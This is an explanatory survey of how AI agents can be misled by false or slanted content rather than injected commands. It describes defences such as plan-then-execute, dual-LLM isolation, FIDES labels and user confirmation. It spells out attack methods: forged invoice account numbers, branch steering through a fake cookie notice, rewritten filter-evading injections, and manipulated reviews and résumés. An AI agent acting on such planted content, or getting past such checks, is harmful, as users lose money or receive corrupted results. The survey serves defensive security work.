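# Manipulating AI agents through false or slanted content when injected commands are blocked

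## How content can mislead an agent that ignores commands

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps and can use tools such as a search engine, an email account or a web browser. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, and some of them may want to misuse it. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a command in an email, web page or file, and the model obeys it as if it came from the user. Developers train models to disregard planted commands. They also build agents in which a planted command cannot change the sequence of actions.

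Ignoring commands does not protect an agent from false content. An invoice can show the wrong bank account, and a product page can give false information about a refund, without containing any command. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, coined the term "attack by content" for misleading an agent with false, slanted or incomplete information that contains no instruction.

### How an agent works

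*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The user makes a request in ordinary language. The model reasons about it and issues a tool call, a structured command with arguments, such as the address and text of an email. Software around the model runs the call and returns the result. The model reads the result and chooses the next call, repeating this until it can give a final answer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some tools only collect information, while others change something in the world. An agent with both can read a stranger's text at one step and send money or email at the next.

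Retrieval-augmented generation is a simpler arrangement. Software searches a collection of documents, or the web, for passages related to a question, and a model uses them to answer. This lets the model use facts it did not learn in training. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, retrieval would be of little value if the passages did not affect the answer. An agent that disregarded everything written by strangers would be very safe, but it could not do tasks such as comparing two airlines.

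The model receives both its instructions and the retrieved material as natural language through the same channel. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) consider this shared channel the root of prompt injection.

Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. A common test is *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The success rate depends heavily on the test conditions. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent.

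Newer models resist injected commands far better. According to The Decoder, browser agents running Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic, which developed both, calls its Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on a similar outside benchmark. OpenAI was less hopeful in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). These tests measure whether an agent resists injected instructions, so even an attack success rate of zero doesn't show whether the agent would believe a false price.

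### Why filters give no guarantee

The obvious defence is a filter that inspects incoming text and removes whatever looks malicious. Filters stop many attacks and can have excellent published scores, but an attacker can rewrite a text until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most of those defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

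Ma and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. PIGuard, a purpose-built filter, blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attack texts on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. A second language model then rewrote the texts over six rounds, with no feedback except whether each attempt had worked, and the success rate rose to 28.0 percent. (On Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose only to 4.6 percent.) On GPT-4o-mini, 17.3 percent of the attacks got past PIGuard when the user had spelled out the action and all its details, compared with 54.2 percent when the user had left the action itself to outside content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Ma and colleagues explain that an injection can then take the form of ordinary data, so a filter trained to spot instructions can miss it. Making the filter stricter would further reduce the share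 of ordinary tasks that agents complete, which PIGuard already cut by a quarter to a half because it also removed harmless text that the agents needed.

Malicious content is hardest to detect when it contains no instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that for a filter facing a well-developed attack, spotting malicious input becomes the same problem as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts did no better than chance when judging deception from surface features. Language models can also imitate the style of reliable writing. A filter can't determine from an invoice's wording whether the account number belongs to the supplier, because that is a fact about the supplier and its bank.

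### Two designs that assume the model can be fooled

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume the model is vulnerable and ask what the surrounding system can still guarantee. They argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs, and most of what follows builds on two of them.

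In the plan-then-execute design, the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe. The model lists two tool calls based on the request alone: read today's calendar, then write an email to John Doe's address, with the body still blank. The assistant opens the calendar only after the list is set. If an entry contains a command to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the system will not add that step to the list.

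The other design splits the work between two models. A planner decides which tools to call and never reads untrusted material. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but cannot call tools or change the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) credits this split to the programmer Simon Willison, who called it the "dual-LLM pattern". The planner would be exposed again if it read the quarantined model's output, so Willison proposed passing results through placeholders. For example, the quarantined model extracts an email address from a document, and ordinary software stores it under a variable name. The planner can then ask for an email to go to "the address in that variable" without seeing the address, which the software fills in when it makes the call.

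The two designs combine easily. In the schedule example, the planner writes a short program that fetches the calendar, has the quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to John Doe. The program then runs as written.

The fixed plan that protects an agent also prevents it from handling a request whose steps depend on what it finds, such as the online to-do list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their designs keep an agent from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for firmer security on the tasks it can still do.

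### What a fixed plan leaves open

The body of the email is still blank when the planner finishes, and the calendar's contents will fill it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an injection in the calendar data could change the message to the boss in any way the attacker likes. In the kind of email and calendar assistant they discuss, an attacker can add text to the calendar by sending an invitation.

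An attacker can exploit this in two ways. The entry might contain a command telling the model that formats the text to add or drop something, which a better-trained model might refuse. Or the entry might be false, such as a two o'clock meeting that nobody has arranged. In that case, it contains no command for the formatting model to refuse. The model copies the entry correctly, the program sends the email to the right person, and John Doe reads that his employee is busy at two.

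Control-flow integrity means that every action the agent takes belongs to the plan made from the user's request. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2005 paper by Abadi and three co-authors that used the term for conventional software. Data-flow integrity means that outcomes stay within what the user authorized, even when they depend on untrusted data. The fixed plan gives the schedule assistant control-flow integrity, but whether it also has data-flow integrity depends on what the user meant by "today's schedule". The false meeting is within bounds if the user authorized sending whatever the calendar contains, but not if the user meant only the meetings that will really take place. The plan doesn't record which the user meant.

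In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define a stricter standard, data-flow security, as the guarantee that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of tool calls or the values that decide between alternatives. They write that separating the planner from the quarantined model secures the control flow but does not prevent attacks on the data. Forbidding untrusted data from influencing anything important could close this gap, but many legitimate tasks require that influence. Girrens and Wang measured the effect of such a restriction with SPA, an agent system that rejects any plan in which less trusted data would drive an action requiring more trusted data. SPA uses integrity labels, which record whether an untrusted party could have influenced a piece of data. The attack they tested on AgentDojo had a success rate of zero. However, the share of tasks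 the agent could complete fell from 53.0 to 29.0 percent in one of its two planning modes, mainly because the check also rejected legitimate plans that used outside information.

### Commands and lies

Schlichtkrull places "attacks by content" in a grid that sorts attacks by who delivers them and whether they consist of instructions or data.

| | Instruction | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** (the user delivers it) | A user types a command meant to override the model's rules | A user talks the model into breaking its rules with a persuasive story |
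| **Indirect** (a third party leaves it in material the agent reads) | A document contains a command to the agent | A document contains a claim meant to mislead the agent |

The user is the attacker in the upper row and the victim, or at least the person whose task goes wrong, in the lower row. The lower left cell holds what OpenAI calls prompt injection, and the lower right cell holds attacks by content. Schlichtkrull bases the case for treating attacks by content separately on two messages that an agent might find while shopping for airline tickets. Both offer tickets for £100. One includes an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other includes a promise that the website will refund 90 percent of the price after three days.

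The message about competitors contains a command, which a filter or a well-trained model can catch. The message about the refund is an ordinary commercial offer. If it is true, the ticket costs £10 after the refund and a sensible agent should buy it. If it is a lie, the agent has paid a swindler £100. An honest seller and a dishonest one would use the same words, so any rule based only on the wording will either reject good offers or accept fraudulent ones.

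Content can mislead an agent through outright falsehood, but Schlichtkrull also lists omitted details, fallacious arguments and one-sided presentation, all long familiar from advertising and propaganda. Making agents hard to persuade is not the remedy. "Persuadability is a feature, not a bug", he writes, because an agent that looks things up is supposed to change its mind based on what it finds. The agent needs a way to judge which claims to believe, and this requires evidence from outside the page where a claim appears.

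In practice, the table's columns can overlap. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by pretext and false context, and such a message may surround a command with several false statements. Attacks that fit only one column are more useful for working out what a defence guarantees, because better command blocking will not stop an attack that still works with every command removed.

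### Where false content does harm

Even when injected commands are blocked, a false statement can distort the answer the user receives, a value the agent passes to a tool, or the agent's choice between branches of its plan.

A manipulated answer is the easiest effect to overlook, because the agent takes no action that a security system would log. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. A submission includes text calling it the best work in its field, and the agent reviews it too favourably without making any improper tool call. They call this "judgment manipulation" and find that CaMeL, a system that takes its sequence of tool calls from the user's request and tracks where data may flow, does not cover it. Formal definitions of the threat differ on whether to include such cases.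 Qu and colleagues require that a verdict stay the same when someone adds material irrelevant to the task, while the definition in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concerns what an injection reveals about the user's data beyond what the task already reveals.

Claims can even work better than commands. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) edited one of the web pages that two Claude models used to recommend restaurants and wildlife tours, with up to 20 rewrites per trial. In the visible text, claims brought the chosen business to first place in 10 of 12 trials, and commands did so in 2 of 12. The exact ratio means little because the trials were few and covered only four combinations of question and model. Still, a defence that removed every command would not have prevented most of these successes. Asking the user to approve risky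 actions would not have helped much either, because a recommendation involves no transfer or message to approve.

A false value passed to a tool does harm through an action the user wanted. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details, then on Tuesday tells the agent to pay it. The invoice contains the attacker's account number. Every step of the plan is correct (find the stored invoice, take the account number, pay), but the money goes to the attacker. The invoice also contains a malicious instruction, but the fraud would work without it. The system can't simply require account numbers to come from the user, because the user delegated the task to avoid looking the number up.

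An agent must choose between branches when its plan contains conditions. Because the planner cannot see the screen in advance, a browser agent's plan may include a step such as "if a cookie notice is on the screen, click it away". An attacker who controls an advertisement can make it look like a cookie notice. The quarantined model then reports a notice, the agent clicks, and the browser opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for falsifying what an agent observes so that it takes a harmful path already present in its approved plan.

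Content can still mislead a quarantined model that can only answer yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that checks whether each file in a set contains an invoice and emails the matching ones to the accounts department. Because the quarantined model returns only yes or no, a malicious file cannot pass a command to the rest of the system, but it can still cause a false yes. An attacker could get the same result, they note, by replacing the file with an actual invoice, in which case the yes would be correct.

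### Retrieved data and training data

Writers on AI security use "poisoning" for two kinds of attack. One corrupts material that a finished model reads while it works, such as a web page or a document in a company's collection. The other corrupts the data developers use to train the model, which changes the model itself. Kim and colleagues sort attacks by the access they require. An outsider can inject malicious data by editing something the agent may later retrieve. They classify planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in the model that a later input sets off, as requiring access to the agent's internal components, and they consider it less practical.

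The remedies also differ. Deleting a false web page protects every agent that has not yet read it, but a corrupted model carries the fault into each new task, whatever it reads. An agent's memory falls between these two cases. Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning as an attack by someone with internal access, yet in the Acme example an ordinary document put the false account number into the agent's storage on Monday, and the number caused harm a day later with the model unchanged. The attacks examined here corrupt what an agent retrieves, including what it stores and reads again, and they work on a model whose training was sound.

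## An office assistant that labels data by trust

Software can permit or block an action based on where the data behind it came from, without judging the wording of any document. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied this idea at Microsoft in an agent called FIDES and tested it on office tasks such as reading email, sending messages and paying bills. In information-flow control, a long-established computer security technique, software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the data is moved and combined, and checks them before a sensitive operation.

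### How labels attach and combine

FIDES gives data an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists the people who may read it. Software wrapped around each tool attaches both labels as the tool fetches data. It can label the parts of an email separately, because a mail server can authenticate the sender's address while anyone may have written the body. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out trusted.

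When the agent mixes data, FIDES combines the labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔. A single untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted:

trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers common to both sources. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

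A language model mixes everything in its input, and FIDES cannot reliably tell which parts affected the output, so it gives the output the join of all the input labels. One stranger's email in the conversation makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, including its next tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result of repeated mixing "label explosion", where every item ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

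### Hidden results and typed answers

FIDES avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's conversation. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each field's label with the conversation's label. If a field would make the conversation less trusted, the software stores its value in memory and shows the planner only a variable name. The other fields stay visible. This refines Willison's placeholders because it hides only the data that would restrict the planner's later actions.

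Suppose the user asks for a summary of the three latest emails, to go to a colleague as a chat message.

1. The planner calls the email tool and receives variable names in place of the email bodies.
2. It asks a quarantined model to summarise the contents of those variables. The software stores the summary in a new variable and labels it untrusted.
3. It calls the messaging tool, giving the colleague's name from the user's request and the variable that holds the summary. The software fills in the text and then checks the call before running it.

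An email cannot add a recipient or an extra step, but it can still ruin the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to return nothing.

For other requests, such as "if someone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar", the planner needs information from the emails. It can specify the type of answer, and the quarantined model then reads the emails and returns only yes or no, or one option from a fixed list. A technique called constrained decoding prevents the model from producing any other output. The planner then reads the answer and continues.

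FIDES adds the answer type to the label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no value to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text, because one bit cannot contain a command. After a "yes", the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

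The planner may also open a variable and read all of it. The conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks most consequential actions from that point on.

### The check before each tool call

Ordinary software, not a language model, checks every tool call before it runs. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. Under the trusted-action rule, a consequential call runs only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. Under the permitted-flow rule, data may go only to people on its list of readers. If a call breaks an applicable rule, it does not run, and the planner receives a notice and can try something else.

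The benchmark applied a looser version of the trusted-action rule to the tool for sending money. It checked whether the decision to call the tool was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments. This version would let the Acme fraud through, because the user asked for the payment, which makes the decision trusted, and the attacker's account number is in an argument the rule does not check. The full rule would block the fraud, but it would also block payment of every honest invoice whose account number arrived by email.

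*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises the same concern about tool arguments, which can carry an attacker's data even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Some newer systems focus on these arguments. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists one, Agent-Sentry, that tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced sensitive arguments. Such tracking can find the risky account number, but the developer still has to decide what the agent should do with it.

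### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Costa and colleagues define which tasks an agent can complete without looking at the data. They write a task as t = (q, T, D), where q is the user's request, T is the list of tools and D is the set of starting states the agent might face. Each state d in D is one possible content of the mailbox, files and accounts. The expression ⟦t⟧ d stands for all the sequences of actions that solve the task in state d. The subscript ¬Query removes the agent's calls to the language model, leaving only tool calls and the final reply. A task is data independent if

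⋂_{d ∈ D} (⟦t⟧ d)|¬Query ≠ ∅

A task is data independent if at least one sequence of tool calls and a final reply solves it in every possible state. Otherwise, it is data dependent.

Forwarding the three latest emails is data independent, because the agent can fetch them and pass them on by variable name whatever they contain. The meeting request is data dependent, because the agent must create an event if and only if an email asks for a meeting, so no fixed sequence of actions is right in both cases.

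In a data-independent task, a false email can change what a message contains or which value a tool receives. In a data-dependent task, it can also change which actions the agent takes, and this risk grows when an agent operates a computer through a plan with many branches. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a hotel booked if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the ratings and returns "true", and the planner makes the reservation, as it would if the ratings were inflated.

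Data-dependent tasks are common in some kinds of office work. Costa and colleagues classify about 43 percent of AgentDojo's tasks in the chat program Slack and 44 percent of its banking tasks as data-dependent, compared with 10 percent of its travel tasks and 5 percent of its email and calendar tasks.

### Results on AgentDojo

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo suite. The test used GPT-4o and the attack that had worked best against that model. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. The basic agent also stopped every injection once it had the same checks as FIDES. With the checks on, the hidden variables mainly helped FIDES finish more work.

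Averaging the paper's completion rates over the four test environments shows how much more:

| Model and setting | Basic agent | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, checks off | 84.3% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, checks on | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| o1, checks off | 84.0% | 77.6% |
| o1, checks on | 44.4% | 60.8% |

With the checks on in both agents, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, an early reasoning model. Costa and colleagues also report that, with the checks off, the hiding mechanism lowers task completion by only 6.3 points. That figure is for o1, and the drop with GPT-4o was 23.7 points. Neither figure includes the effect of the checks. With o1, task completion falls from 84.0 percent for the unprotected basic agent to 60.8 percent for the fully protected FIDES. Much of this loss is intended, since many banking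 tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

The count of zero leaves out attacks that only change text. In one travel task, the attacker wants the agent to tell the user that a certain place is gorgeous and worth visiting. Costa and colleagues say they do not protect against this, because it neither alters the planner's actions nor leaks private data. The text keeps its untrusted label, which an interface could display. The tests also left out constrained decoding, which most of the benchmark's tasks did not need, so the results do not measure how well typed answers work. Like other injection tests, these do not show how the system handles false invoices or reviews.

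### Endorsement and recovery

An agent can still finish a task after a call is blocked if a person makes an exception. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with an agent called Prudentia, which can ask the user for endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. In the paper's example, an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential tool call. The user must approve all ten calls if the agent reads the email without endorsement, but only has to answer one question if they endorse the email first.

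Prudentia also gives the planner the labels and policies that apply, so the planner can look for a plan that breaks no rule. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make. On AgentDojo with the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human interventions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent for FIDES. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of tasks with no human involvement, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES.

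Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without attacks and assumed that the user would approve each request. They counted how often the agent would interrupt the user, but did not study whether people endorse the right emails. A mistake can also do more harm when the user endorses a whole email, since that may permit ten bad actions, while wrongly approving a single call permits only one.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, limited the exception to a single call. When their system blocks a call, it looks for permitted ways to proceed, such as getting a ruling from a person or a fixed rule. The ruling applies only to that exact call and doesn't change the label on the data. The agent can also send untrusted material to a temporary branch of the conversation, which returns one answer from a closed set and keeps the material itself out of the main conversation. In 1,320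 protected test runs, they observed no successful attacks, and the system completed 64.2 to 91 percent of tasks.

They also prove that an agent can never clear a missing-trust block by reading more, because each new source can only lower the combined label or leave it unchanged. If the agent confirms an invoice by looking up the supplier's account number on the supplier's website, the result is still untrusted even if the two numbers match. The match is evidence that the number is correct, but the labels record only where data came from.

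A digital signature does not solve this problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documents from a known author could justify a looser policy, but cautions that authentication proves where a document came from, not that it is correct. Kim and colleagues list principled rules for relaxing labels among the field's open problems.

### Tracing text after a model has rewritten it

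Other work tries to make the labels more precise. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which examines the record of a finished run and estimates whether a particular untrusted source influenced a particular action. Security researchers call this taint tracking. NeuroTaint first looks for copied wording and then for similar meaning, so it can recognise passages the model has paraphrased. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained something neutral.

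NeuroTaint also stores labels along with the agent's memory. In one test case, an agent saves a confidential sales forecast on day one and copies it into a report on day four. A tracker that discards its labels when a session ends would miss this connection. It would also miss the account number that the Acme agent stored on Monday and used on Tuesday.

Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained real influence from source to action. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark of unsafe actions, they scored almost the same, 0.994 and 0.993. The large gap appears on a task that FIDES was not built for. It deliberately assumes that any untrusted text in view may have influenced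 an action, and it blocks actions as they happen, while NeuroTaint works after the run and blocks nothing.

Better tracing would reduce needless blocks and help an investigator find the document that led to a bad payment. But it would not show before the payment that the document was false, because an honest invoice influences a payment in the same way.

### Twenty invoices

An example shows the value of a narrow answer type. Suppose a company asks its agent to pay whichever of twenty emailed invoices are due. Nineteen are genuine, and one is a forged bill for £900. The planner gives each invoice to a separate quarantined model, which sees no other invoice and can answer only "due" or "not due". A program then pays the invoices marked "due".

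Twenty such answers can form 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, but the forger controls only one answer and so can choose between only two of them. A single model that read all twenty invoices together could have let the forger influence every answer, and a model that returned free text could have let the forger pass on a command. Reading each invoice in isolation and allowing only two possible answers limits the damage to one false "due", which would cost the company £900. If the forger sends several invoices, the loss is at most the sum of their amounts.

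This limit on the number of answers does not limit the amount of money. If the program takes the sum from the invoice, the forger can write £90,000 as easily as £900, and the same single bit will release it. A spending limit set by the company would cap the loss.

The narrow type also doesn't make the answer true. The forged invoice shows a supplier, an amount and a payment date that has passed. A quarantined model that reads it carefully will answer "due", and a more capable model will probably give the same answer, because the page contains no command and no visible mistake. Kravchenko and colleagues write that an isolated reader under an attacker's influence "can still select an allowed false value", but here the reader selects one without being under anyone's influence.

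Whether the company owes the money depends on facts outside the invoice. The company's own purchase orders would help, if outsiders cannot edit them. A program that paid only invoices matching an open order would reject a bill for goods nobody ordered. A forger who copied a genuine order and changed only the account number would pass that check, so the program should also take the account number from the company's supplier records.

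### Files, reviews and résumés

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues noted that a real invoice would have the same effect as a file that tricks an isolated reader into answering yes. Several of their ten case studies have the same gap.

The first of these is an assistant that searches a computer for files, for example to gather all tax documents in one folder. A fixed plan is not enough protection here, because even if it allows only searching and moving, an injection could make the agent find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive. The safer design gives each file to its own quarantined model, which returns yes or no, or a category from a fixed list. A malicious file can then affect only how the agent treats that file, though the file may still end up in the wrong folder.

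False reviews can mislead a product recommender. In the design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer, a separate model reduces each review to fixed categories such as "good price" and "easy to use". The system then adds up the results and lists the best products. A malicious review can still earn a favourable mark in every category, but so can an ordinary positive review. Reading each review separately keeps it from changing how the system reads the others, but does not limit how many reviews one person writes. Defences that take a vote among isolated readers also depend on how many false texts an attacker can supply.

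In résumé screening, a quarantined model turns each application into fields such as years of experience and level of education. This stops an applicant from planting an instruction to ignore candidates from a rival company, but the applicant can still claim ten years of experience instead of two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that a particularly good-looking résumé would also rise in the ranking. They suggest linking each extracted value to the passage that supports it, so that a recruiter can check the model's work. The link would expose a value that the model made up or took from an injected command, but not an applicant's lie, because the linked passage would contain the same false claim.

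Their comparison with honest documents is a reasonable test of the software. If an attack achieves no more than an ordinary document could, the agent has not given the attacker any new power. But the comparison assumes that a person would have accepted the ordinary document. A bookkeeper might have phoned the supplier first, and a recruiter might have called a former employer. An agent that replaces these people without taking over their checks makes a lie more likely to work, even if the agent is immune to every injected command. Other people can also lose out even when the reader is isolated, as when an applicant with invented experience takes someone else's place on a shortlist of five.

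### Asking the user to confirm

User confirmation is the usual fallback when the automatic rules cannot decide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say it suits the email assistant fairly well because someone at a desktop computer can review a message before it goes out. Reviewing by voice is harder, and even an attentive user may miss data hidden in non-printing characters. They also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

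An experiment with 1,053 paid testers supports the warning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers used a coding agent and answered its permission prompts. Once per session, the experimenters replaced a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests.

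Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated replacement for the prompts, and that replacement blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial setting with nothing of their own at risk, and might have been more careful outside the test. But a false invoice is harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command, so the test may understate the problem for attacks that use false or slanted content.

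Evidence from real use supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt did not make clear what the action would do.

Asking less often should help, and this is the strongest argument for endorsement. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives five hundred and has stopped reading them, but its results come from modelling, not a study of people. Anthropic's figures offer some support from real users, who rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Users may have had more reasons to change a plan, so the gap does not prove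 they read plans more carefully. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

The content of the prompt matters as well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studied human reviewers and found that most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing them the relevant evidence. Stating the consequences plainly seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, though the size of that effect was very uncertain. The paper warns that a confident but wrong summary could mislead the reviewer. The risk is especially high when the evidence comes from the attacker. A prompt to pay Acme £900 might show the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, all copied from the forged invoice, and the user would find that they matched the invoice. To catch the fraud, the user would need to see something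 the forger did not write, such as the account that received the company's last payment to Acme.

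## Computer-use agents steered within an approved plan

A computer-use agent operates a computer as a person does, by looking at screenshots, moving the pointer, clicking and typing, so it can use applications and websites that offer no special tools for software. A fixed plan is much harder to write for this kind of agent than for an office assistant. The planner has to decide every step without seeing the screen, so it must prepare for each situation the agent might meet. False content can then determine which of the prepared steps the agent takes.

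### Why the plan needs so many branches

A tool call that sends an email to a given address has the same effect every time, whereas a click at a given point on the screen may log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is displayed there. The planner also has little information about the state in which the agent will start. If the user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester, the browser may be closed, open on a blank page or already on a weather site, and each case needs different first steps.

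In CaMeL-NOVA, which Foerster and colleagues built on CaMeL, the planner deals with this uncertainty by repeating a pattern of three steps throughout the plan:

1. **Observe.** The program has the quarantined model describe the screen, or fetches the text of the page.
2. **Verify.** A separate model call compares that description with a condition the planner predicted, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
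3. **Act.** The program follows the branch written for that answer. The quarantined model finds the position of the button, the software clicks there, and a further check establishes whether the screen changed.

The planner writes all of this, including the fallbacks, before the agent looks at anything. If one description of a button finds nothing, for example, the plan tries another. Foerster and colleagues compared the resulting plans with those that CaMeL needs on AgentDojo, where the tools have names and typed arguments:

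| Average per plan | AgentDojo tools | Screen, basic instructions | Screen, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

The last row matters most for security. In the AgentDojo plans, 79.4 percent of branch conditions depend only on values inside the plan, such as a loop counter, which an outsider cannot change. In the CaMeL-NOVA plans, the share is only 9.4 percent, so an average plan for operating a screen has about 24 places where on-screen content can change what the agent does next.

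Much of this branching comes from the screen rather than the task. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that web agents should write programs that use trusted site interfaces whenever the user's request determines the steps. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent of this kind. Websites often don't document their operations, so someone has to prepare an interface for each site before Baya can use that site.

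### How much work the agent still completes

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications, and report that it retains up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. They gave it five attempts at each of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, and it solved 62 at least once. On a single attempt it solved 31, or 28.4 percent. To get the 57 percent figure in practice, a user would need a way to recognise which of the five attempts had worked.

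They also report a 19 percent improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, but this compares three protected attempts with one unprotected attempt. With one attempt each, the figures are 22.0 percent with protection and 24.4 percent without, by their counts.

Two other teams later tested the design and got lower results. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.17 percent on 400 web tasks, against 55.12 percent for an unprotected agent. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports 8.3 percent on 36 OSWorld tasks, against 58.3 percent. A weak planner can't explain the first result, because Choudhary and colleagues used GPT-5, the best of the nine planners that Foerster and colleagues tried.

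Most of this loss seems avoidable. Choudhary and colleagues propose Secure-CUA, a system in which the planner writes a short program for each action instead of one program for the whole task. The planner also sees the page, but placeholders cover every region that outsiders can edit. Secure-CUA completed 53.55 percent of the same web tasks, though it took about three times as long as the unprotected agent and relied on handwritten rules for what to cover.

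### The false cookie notice

Nearly every browsing plan includes a routine for dismissing cookie notices, and CaMeL-NOVA's standing instructions tell the planner to include one. Foerster and colleagues used this routine in their branch-steering attack, in which the agent clicks an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice and lands on the attacker's site.

The planner cannot easily prevent this because it is not given any information about which page is on the screen, so it cannot restrict the program to notices from a particular site. Each search for a notice uses whatever is on the screen at that moment. The attacker can therefore place the false notice on a page the agent will reach later, or send the agent through a harmless site first if the original site checks where its advertisements lead. The attack failed against some plans, for instance when the program searched only for real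 buttons and the advertisement was an image.

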